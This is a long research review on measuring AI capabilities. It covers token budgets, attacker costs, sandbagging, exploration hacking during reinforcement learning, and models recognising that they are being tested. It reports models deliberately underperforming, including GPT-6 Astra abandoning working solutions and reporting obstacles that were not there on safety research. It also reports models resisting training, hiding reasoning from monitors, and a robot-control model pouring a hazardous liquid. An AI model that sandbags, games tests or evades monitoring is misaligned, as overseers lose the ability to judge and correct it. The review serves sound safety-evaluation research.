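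Giving an agent more tokens can also fail to improve its results. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that higher token use was not reliably associated with higher success in coding. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured the quality of agents' solutions to open-ended problems as they used more tokens. The solutions improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually were worse than those from independent attempts using the same total number of tokens. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the benefit of very large budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

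AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A developer who tests only the latest model, even at a high budget, can therefore overlook a skill that an older model still in use has.

### Cost and what attackers would spend

At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost about $3,550 per model, which is little for a developer or a government. Longer tasks cost more. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens, which would cost $1,200 per attempt at $60 for 50 million.

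Whether an attacker would pay depends on the cost per success, which Irregular defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost fell as the budget grew and then rose again. AISI and Irregular had expected this because extra tokens eventually go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. In AISI's example, a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, so short attempts use 40 million tokens per success and long ones use up to 167 million. An attacker might then prefer many short attempts, but tasks that the model never solves within 2 million tokens require longer runs.

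Even so, the price is low compared with human labour. The survey by McFadyen and colleagues lists a cost limit of about $80 for an attempt at "The Last Ones", or about $4 for each hour the attack would take an expert. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that small companies have been fairly safe because few attackers have the necessary expertise, and those who have it pursue more valuable targets. If a model can supply the expertise for tens of dollars, that protection weakens. Falling token prices would weaken it further, because a capability that is too expensive to use at release can become affordable without any change to the model.

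However, money may not be the main limit on a real attack. In AISI's undefended networks, the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. A long run with many failed attempts gives defenders more chances to notice the attack, so an attacker in a well-defended network might have to stop long before using 100 million tokens.

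## Models that underperform on purpose

Better prompts and larger budgets raise a score only if the model makes full use of them. A model that sandbags (deliberately underperforms) can fail a test at any budget. A weak test usually delays detection only until a more capable model passes it, but a sandbagging model can keep failing however capable it becomes, until someone removes the behaviour or the model uses the skill outside a test.

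A model can deliberately underperform because a developer trained it to, because a prompt told it to, or because doing so serves its own goals. Most experiments cover the first two cases because researchers can produce them on demand. These experiments show which detection methods work, but not how often models underperform without being trained or told to.

Training can also produce the behaviour by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. A developer might try to erase dangerous knowledge with a method that only hides it. Or a developer might train a model to stop refusing openly, and the model might give poor answers instead.

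### Early demonstrations

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge. The models' scores on general tests held up. This showed that a model can underperform selectively when instructed, so good results elsewhere do not prove that its score on the dangerous questions reflects its full ability.

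Meinke and colleagues came closer to the third case in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet took an arithmetic test after reading in a document that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when a high score had good consequences. The researchers did not instruct it to fail, but they wrote the scenario so that failing would let it keep those skills.

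### What evaluators have found in current models

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for models that hide misconduct of their own accord. They put 13 open-weight reasoning models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.1, in obviously artificial situations where a forbidden action would avert a threat, such as the model's decommissioning. None of the models showed signs of behaving well only because someone was watching. Most either declined out of honesty or took the forbidden action even though they recognised the test. The study did not test whether models score low on purpose, so it is only indirect evidence about sandbagging.

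Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, asked leading models questions about biosecurity and varied how much the prompt told them about their situation. When it told them only that they were in training, most answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid disclosing something harmful. The most detailed prompt explained the training, encouraged strategic reasoning and supplied a plan for underperforming. With that prompt, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. Because the prompt supplied the plan, these drops are better evidence about how models behave when told to underperform than about their own aims.

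In a second experiment, 12 models found the same kinds of information in files while they worked. A language model then read their reasoning and judged whether they had underperformed to avoid being changed by training. It judged that they had in 23.3% of the trials with the most information and 17.9% of those with the least. With 240 trials at each level, chance could explain the difference. Many models reasoned about the training but did not then underperform.

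The wrong answers that models gave to avoid disclosing harmful information are disguised refusals, and they lower a dangerous-capability score just as open refusals do. They are harder to notice because an evaluator who counts refusals will record them as mistakes. Testing a helpful-only version of the model should reduce the problem, if removing the open refusals also removes the disguised ones.

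Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI found something similar in GPT-6 Astra. Its researchers noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described in the prompt as either capabilities research or safety research. The model met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria under the capabilities description and about 10% under the safety description. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had not behaved this way.

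The model's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. He suggested the model may have found the tasks suspect without wanting to refuse openly. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a task's description can lower a current model's score without anyone intending it.

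Developers have also begun to check their own evaluations. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging or refusal. The transcripts came from the finished model and two partially trained versions. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag repeatedly without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour weakens that assumption, although it occurred on research tasks and in a different company's model.

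Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports "no new concerning alignment properties" in the model, but the company's 2026 Risk Report treats sandbagging as possible. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic allows that a model might lower its scores because a human told it to or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of being deployed.

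Small changes in scores are especially hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than before on one group of biological tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz raises sandbagging as a possible reason, but he offers no direct evidence, and ordinary variation between models could produce the same decline.

### Scores below chance

Someone who guesses on a true-or-false test gets about half the answers right, so someone who gets only 10% right on a long test almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this reasoning to catch people who feign memory loss and other impairments. It produces few false accusations, but it misses most people who are faking, because few of them score that low.

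*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried the method on three language models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which were instructed to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. A model that guessed at random would average 50 correct answers per subject, and would get 30 or fewer only about once in 1,000 tests. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing.

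Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, complied, but it did so by choosing option E or F 58% of the time, wherever the right answer was, rather than by identifying the right answers and avoiding them. In physics, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on questions whose right answer was E and fell by 23 points on those whose right answer was A.

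When Cacioli asked more specifically for the least likely answer, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%. Qwen could therefore avoid right answers, but the general instruction to underperform did not make it do so. Llama stayed at or above chance even with the specific instruction.

Cacioli suggests checking whether a model's choice of answer letters has shifted. This check would have exposed Llama, but it requires comparison answers that the evaluator knows to be honest. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could defeat this check too. Neither test works on tasks without fixed options, such as writing software.

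Prompting alone may not reliably make a model write bad code. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform on programming tasks, yet still produced correct code. This also suggests that reading a model's reasoning can reveal an intention to underperform that its score does not. However, Jang and colleagues succeeded in getting a model to write faulty programs by training it.

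### A blind test of the detection methods

Most detection studies begin with a model the researchers know is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, instead set up a contest in which the detecting side did not know which models were honest, so they could count false accusations as well as missed cases.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked, so the red team could prove that both had the skills they were hiding. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking exercises. The other three models did not underperform on purpose, but the red team gave two of them harmless quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning, to cause false alarms.

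A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they underperformed. It could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be honest, but not with the other four. It first worked for 160 person-hours without training the models, then for another 80 with permission to train them. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest one was.

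| Model | True behaviour | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with quirks | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with quirks | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence to meet the rules for winning. Even so, its errors were serious. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar, a sandbagging model, as the only one fit for deployment.

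In that phase, the team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. An automated reader wrongly flagged Baobab as sandbagging, partly because Baobab's score of 49.9% was so close to 50%. Yew was a copy of the trusted Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model that seemed so large to perform better, so it interpreted Yew's ordinary failures as deliberate.

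Prompting was no more reliable. The team tried solved examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform. Honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes in response to irrelevant text. The only useful result was an eight-point rise in Oak's hacking score, but the team had no principled way to distinguish it from the improvements in honest models.

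The same methods had done better in a practice game, where the red team made little effort to fool the detectors. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and flagged none of the three that were not sandbagging. Jang and colleagues also found that a language model reading only final answers could distinguish their underperforming models from smaller models that lacked the skill. But those underperforming models had learned to underperform by reasoning about it explicitly, which Jang and colleagues expect made them easier to catch.

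### Looking inside the model

The blue team also trained linear probes to recognise deception. It asked each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, presented true and false statements, and trained the probes to distinguish the resulting internal states. It then applied them to the models' work on the tests.

This was arguably the best method of the first phase. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, and no other model's were so consistent. The team did not act on the result because it could not be sure what the probe was measuring. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that Cedar's scores were lower when it had the password, as they should be if the probe was detecting the underperformance.

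The team had reason to be cautious, because the harmless writing habits of Baobab and Oak also set off the probes. Maple looked suspicious only because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues used more. The probes missed Oak's sandbagging entirely. Natarajan and colleagues have since found that probes vary between models and generalise poorly across kinds of deception, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

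Tice and colleagues proposed a different internal test in 2024. They added random noise to a model's weights and measured whether its score rose. Noise normally damages a skill, but it may first disrupt whatever makes the model underperform. If *A*(σ) is the model's accuracy with noise of size σ, the improvement ratio is

ξ = max *A*(σ) / *A*(0),

where the maximum is over all the noise levels tried. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model was holding back.

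After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this method on Cedar and Oak. The ratio of a model's best score to its starting score averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 where they did not. A model that starts at 40% would then reach a best score of 43.8% or 41.5%, which an evaluator could hardly tell apart. Luck alone can also push the ratio above 1, because the method keeps the best of many results. The ratio was much higher, typically about 2, for models that had only been prompted to sandbag.

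Jang and colleagues had more success. They trained models to underperform in certain contexts, where moderate noise temporarily raised the models' programming scores. In other contexts, the same models' scores fell steadily as the noise increased. Noise therefore exposes some kinds of underperformance, but a score that doesn't rise is only weak evidence of honesty. The many repeated runs would also take a lot of compute on tasks that take an agent hours.

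### Training on a single demonstration

When the blue team could train the models, it used a method similar to the one that had worked on earlier password-locked models. For each test, it took a problem that the tested model had struggled with and one correct solution from a stronger model. It then trained the tested model on that solution many times and kept the version whose score rose most.

On every test where the team tried this directly, Cedar's performance rose by roughly the amount it had been hiding. The team missed Oak because it did not have time to train on tasks that required tools. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

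Models that were not underperforming on purpose also improved. Baobab gained ten points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so the team continued to accuse it of underperforming deliberately. The trusted Llama model gained ten points on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, several models' scores rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

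A demonstration can raise even an honest model's score by correcting a wrong format or approach. The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, far less than training did.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend training the model on the tested task as a precaution. If the score rises after training, the higher score is the one that matters for decisions about safeguards, whatever caused the lower one. But a developer deciding whether to trust the model in other work needs to know why it first scored lower.

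The demonstration has to resemble the task being tested. Although training Cedar on a science question also raised its hacking score by 17 points, training Oak on reasoning or ordinary programming did not reveal its hacking ability. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not improve either model's scores. A developer may therefore need a correct demonstration for every kind of dangerous task, including some that no human can yet perform.

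The results also come from only two sandbagging models in the main game, both built from the same base model. Like earlier password-locked models, they may have been unusually easy to unlock. On the other hand, models that have to reason about whether and how to underperform may reveal themselves in that reasoning, whereas models trained to underperform out of habit might not.

### Why reinforcement learning can fail

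For open-ended tasks, evaluators may have no correct solution to show the model but may still be able to judge its attempts. Reinforcement learning can then improve the model's performance by rewarding the better attempts, though it cannot reward an action the model never tries.

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. The program gives attempt *i* a weight

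*A*(*i*) = (*r*(*i*) − *m*) / *s*,

where *r*(*i*) is its reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Attempts with positive weights become more likely and those with negative weights less likely. When every attempt fails, *r*(*i*) − *m* is zero for all of them, which is the obstacle described earlier for problems that a base model never solves.

Suppose a model could solve a problem but produces a good solution in only one of every 10,000 attempts. With 16 attempts in each group, about one group in 625 contains a good solution. A short training run may include no such group, in which case the evaluator will see the same flat line as for a model that lacks the skill.

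A model might produce this result deliberately. Jang and colleagues use the term "exploration hacking" for when a model strategically changes which actions it tries during reinforcement learning to influence how training changes it. They trained versions of the language model Qwen3-14B to underperform on programming or biosecurity tasks, then tried to recover the skills with reinforcement learning. Some kept scoring low on those tasks throughout the reinforcement learning but still learned normally on others.

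Underperformance was much less durable when it came from a prompt than when it came from training. On one set of programming tasks, a model that was only prompted to underperform recovered its ordinary performance within 100 training steps, while a model trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500. Tests of whether a prompt can make a model fail may therefore be weak evidence of how well trained behaviour survives further training.

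Partial credit can help with eliciting hidden capabilities as well as measuring progress. When a programming task has many test cases, two failed programs can pass different numbers of them and receive different rewards, so training can reinforce the better one. Jang and colleagues found that models had more difficulty resisting training on such tasks than on multiple-choice questions.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because it shows the model correct solutions instead of relying on the model to produce them. On the biosecurity questions, ten steps of fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy from 80% to 98%, as high as an unlocked model reached with reinforcement learning. In programming, about 100 steps restored the hidden ability. For the demonstrations, the researchers selected the best work of a model with only 4 billion parameters.

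Ryd and colleagues tested whether weak teachers can help when nobody can verify most of the answers. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, they trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed. In some runs the model learned to satisfy the weak judge without becoming more accurate, and in others it never tried a correct answer.

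Fine-tuning on ten verified solutions recovered 83–99% of the hidden performance. With demonstrations from Llama 3.1-8B, a much weaker model, fine-tuning alone recovered only 40% in mathematics. When the researchers fine-tuned on a weak teacher's answers and then used reinforcement learning, they recovered 88–99%, because fine-tuning got the model to attempt correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reward. If an evaluator tries reinforcement learning first and sees no improvement, that therefore doesn't prove the model has reached its limit.

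Researchers taught all of these models to underperform. Jang and colleagues tested only one family of models and one form of reinforcement learning, so a different procedure might have recovered more. Their work shows that reinforcement learning can fail to recover a hidden skill, but it does not show that any developer's model has resisted in this way without being trained to.

### Changing what the model believes about a test

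*Propensities Please*, published in October 2026, describes a way to find out whether a model would underperform if it believed that a high score had bad consequences. Researchers can tell the model this in a prompt, but it may not believe them. Haroen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on invented documents written as if the claim were true, a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning. The documents do not need to contain solutions to the test.

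In the sandbagging test, Kimi K2.6 received ordinary data-analysis questions with and without a note describing them as a test of dangerous capabilities, on which a high score would suggest that the model could sabotage research. A prompt had already instructed Kimi to pursue a goal and conceal it, so this experiment concerns instructed behaviour.

Before the fine-tuning, the model underperformed on 43% of the questions that carried the note. It doubted the note in half of its responses, and in those it nearly always answered honestly. After the fine-tuning, it underperformed on 96% of the questions with the note. It never underperformed on questions without the note, before or after the fine-tuning. Its answers to those questions show that it still had the skill, so comparing the two conditions reveals the underperformance.

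The other experiments tested dishonesty and cheating, and used documents to make it more believable that nobody was monitoring the model. Across all the reported experiments, fine-tuning widened the difference between the two conditions by 24 to 68 percentage points. But some versions of the claim had little effect, and Haroen and colleagues usually revised their invented scenarios about three times.

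The main objection is that the fine-tuning might create the behaviour it appears to reveal. Haroen and colleagues checked this using a version of GPT OSS 120B that other researchers had already trained to seek rewards. In an honesty test, fine-tuning raised this model's rate of misconduct from 9% to 33% in cases where it had reason to think it was unmonitored. The same procedure had no such effect on the original GPT OSS 120B, and fine-tuning the reward-seeking version on unrelated documents did not significantly raise its misconduct. Haroen and colleagues conclude that most of the change came from the belief instilled by fine-tuning, although they cannot rule out some change in the model's inclinations.

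Finding no difference proves little, because the model may not have believed the documents, or the scenario may have given it too little reason to underperform. The technique also requires permission to fine-tune the model and can damage its reasoning unless further training prevents this. More capable models might recognise the invented facts as too convenient to be true.

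## Models that recognise they are being tested

Language models often recognise that a task is a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This could delay the detection of a capability if a model that recognises a test has some reason to act differently, does so, and scores lower as a result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. There is strong evidence that models recognise tests, but very little that this lowers their capability scores.

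A simple calculation shows how much depends on the later steps. Suppose a model that always tried would solve a share *S* of the tasks. It recognises a share *r* of them as tests, holds back on a share *a* of those it recognises, and fails whenever it holds back. If the recognised tasks are as hard as the others, its measured score is

*S*(test) = *S*(1 − *ra*).

Suppose a test has a pass mark of 50% and the model recognises 90% of the tasks as test tasks. If the model never holds back, recognising them doesn't change its score. If it holds back on 5% of the tasks it recognises, it needs a true score of 52.4% to pass, so the test detects the capability about five weeks late when successive models gain two points a month. If it holds back on every task it recognises, even a model that could solve every task scores 10% and never passes.

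Recognising a capability test would not obviously make a model do worse on it. Reinforcement learning rewards models for correct answers to questions much like those in tests, so recognising a test could equally lead to more effort. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, appeared better at detecting signs of a test. A model inclined to please its testers would presumably try to score well.

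Recognition is a more direct problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it will deceive a user. A model that recognises such a test can pass by behaving well during it, and the evaluator then learns little about how it behaves otherwise.

Tests of dangerous knowledge can have both problems, because a model that refuses scores zero. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, but it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. The models may have become more cautious because the stakes seemed higher. A helpful-only version of a model should largely avoid this effect.

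### Asking a model whether it sees a test

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model the transcript of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this kind in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

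Li and colleagues updated the method for newer models. They collected 413 transcripts from 29 benchmarks and 333 from sources meant to represent real use, mainly coding sessions and public conversations. They then wrote or borrowed 20 questions about a transcript's origin. Some asked directly whether it was an evaluation. Others were indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. If a model answers *K* of these questions and *v*(*k*) is 1 when answer *k* points to a test and 0 otherwise, the transcript's score is

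*P*(eval) = (1/*K*) Σ *v*(*k*).

Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues instead tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best one for each model. This raised AUROC by up to 0.08 for some models and not at all for others. Recognising a test is a capability, so measurements of it can have an elicitation gap too.

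Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At each of the three closed-model companies, the newest model scored highest among that company's models. Google's score rose from 0.76 to 0.87, and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Anthropic's rise from 0.76 to 0.89 partly reflects size, since Haiku is its small model. The difference between 0.83 in 2025 and 0.89 in 2026 also doesn't reliably measure progress, because the transcripts and questions had changed.

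Li and colleagues also measured how recognisable 13 benchmarks were as tests to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average *P*(eval) was at least 0.83 on every benchmark. On BrowseComp, which asks hard questions that require searching the web, every selected question suggested a test to all three models. The least recognisable transcripts came from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model plays out invented situations with another. GPT-5.4 gave these transcripts the lowest average, about 0.62.

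High *P*(eval) scores on tests do not prove that models recognise them, because models also mistake real use for tests. In another of the study's experiments, which used two questions, real sessions with AI agents received an average *P*(eval) of about 0.5. The score depended partly on which model wrote the replies, and sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like real use to every model. Replacing the original replies showed that most of this difference came from writing style rather than users' tasks.

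The models also interpreted the same clues differently. In one transcript from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the task was to make a financial spreadsheet, and the instructions included a note that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 considered the task ordinary work, reasoning that real workplaces also review what people produce.

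Smaller models rely heavily on format. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights on conversations from Needham's collection, and 24 did better than chance at telling tests from real use. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. On prompts where benchmark-style formatting was equally common in tests and real use, the best score fell to 0.622. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing, because it had mostly been recognising the format.

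### What models write about tests

A model's written reasoning can contain remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Evaluators usually have another language model search for these remarks and report how often they occur. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed being evaluated in up to a third of some runs.

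Models can mention being tested less often even as they get better at identifying tests when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by AISI. When AISI asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 had mentioned being tested unprompted in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths.

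Asking a model after a test whether it knew it was being tested can overstate what it noticed at the time, because the question suggests a test and gives the model another chance to work it out. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its reasoning can understate what it noticed. This problem may be growing. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

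System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show no steady trend in models' remarks about being tested during 2026. Anthropic found significantly more of these remarks in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Opus 4.8 also made more of them than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, although results from Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic appeared confident that the Petri result was wrong. Neither result can settle the question without an independent measure of what the model had recognised.

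### Looking for recognition inside the model

Linear probes offer a third measure. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. If *a*(*x*) is the model's internal state after prompt *x*, the probe's direction is

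*v* = (1/16) Σ [*a*(real user) − *a*(evaluator)].

The position of the model's internal state along this direction indicates whether a new prompt resembles real use or a test. In all six open-weight models, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. This is some evidence that the models distinguish the two contexts, although the benchmark questions and real conversations used in the comparison also differ in topic, style and length.

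The same models rarely mentioned being tested. A language model classified at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark as showing no sign of test awareness. The probe failed to predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation between the probe's scores and the language model's classifications was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no higher than the correlation for a randomly chosen direction.

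Heidari and colleagues could also track awareness through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models, because its developer publishes checkpoints. The probe already distinguished tests from real use in the base model, became more accurate after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. In the 32-billion-weight version, ordinary training that was not aimed at producing awareness raised the share of answers with some sign of it from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning model.

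To check whether internal methods work, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. To make a model signal this, Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most discussion of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol. The researchers then gave the model several kinds of prompt, with and without a statement about whether it was being tested.

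| Source of prompts | § with no statement | § when told it is a test | § when told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

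The model used the symbol most often on capability tests, whose fixed answer formats are easy to recognise. It almost never used it on tests of agents, even when told it was being tested, probably because its training had contained nothing similar. The symbol is therefore a good label only for some kinds of test.

None of the internal methods predicted the symbol reliably. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. A method that translates internal states into words reached 0.72, and a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about internal states reached 0.63. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers picked the best of many readings after seeing the results. On one set designed to study awareness, all three methods performed close to chance.

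### Suppressing recognition

If recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, suppressing that recognition should reverse the change. Hua and colleagues tested this on a model they had trained to act differently when it recognised a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), adjusting the model's internal state made it behave during a test as it did with real users. The researchers could tell that the adjustment worked because they had created the difference themselves, but the experiment does not show whether ordinary models have a similar difference.

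Anthropic tried a similar adjustment on Claude Opus 4.6, which had no such training. Mowshowitz quotes its finding that the model became modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, with limited effects on other tests. This may mean that Opus 4.6 behaves better when it recognises a test, and that ordinary tests therefore overstate its safety. Anthropic also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. The adjustment reduced the model's remarks about being tested much more than its unstated awareness of it, so the experiment may not show the full effect of recognition.

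Other studies differ on how much recognising a test affects models' behaviour. In an earlier study described by Donnelly and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI added or removed models' reasoning about being tested, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made a similar change in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

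*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, illustrates how a model can recognise a test and still act unsafely. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspecting a test may not explain this difference, since the tasks that looked most artificial may also have been those where the danger was most obvious. In one case, a model identified the simulation as a test in its reasoning and noted that refusing might be the correct response. It then decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

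Suppression may work least well on capability tests. When Donnelly and colleagues adjusted their model's internal state towards real use, its use of the symbol fell from 5.0% to 0.2% on HarmBench but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU. Telling the model that it was not being tested reduced the MMLU figure to 0.1%. It is unclear whether this changed what the model recognised or only when it used the symbol.

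### Does recognition lower capability scores?

There is almost no direct evidence for this last step. None of the recognition studies above found that a model scored lower on a capability test because it recognised the test. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on deliberate underperformance, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's arithmetic test, but there the scenario gave the model a reason to fail, which recognising a test does not do by itself.

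Suspicion reduced sandbagging in Haroen and colleagues' test, where Kimi K2.6 rarely underperformed when it doubted the note about dangerous capabilities. A model has less reason to underperform if it recognises that a threat is invented. This result does not rule out a problem with real evaluations, because the same model might act differently if it believed that the score would affect a real decision.

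Donnelly's model is a weak check in the other direction. It marked nearly every MMLU question as a test, but its scores on the capability benchmarks were only slightly below those of the original model. The extra training could explain the drop. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of recognition, because the original model recognised many of the questions as tests too.

Recognising a test can also inflate a model's score. Li and colleagues point out that a model may cheat by exploiting its knowledge that a task is a test. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73% after it found that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. The correction is tiny, but an inflated score would make a capability seem to arrive earlier than it did.

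Evidence is lacking partly because most researchers have studied refusals, honesty or models' remarks about tests, and few have compared a model's capability scores with and without signs of a test. An average over general benchmarks could also hide an effect confined to a few dangerous skills.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Recognition already has practical consequences for tests of behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

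Evaluators can begin by removing obvious clues, such as the sentence about grading in the GDPval task or the answer formats that let smaller models recognise tests. Making tests more interactive may also help. In *SayDo*, models' reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of tasks with a single exchange and 6% of tasks where the model kept controlling the robot. But a model may simply comment less on its situation during a longer task, and Needham's models were best at recognising tests in transcripts of agents at work.

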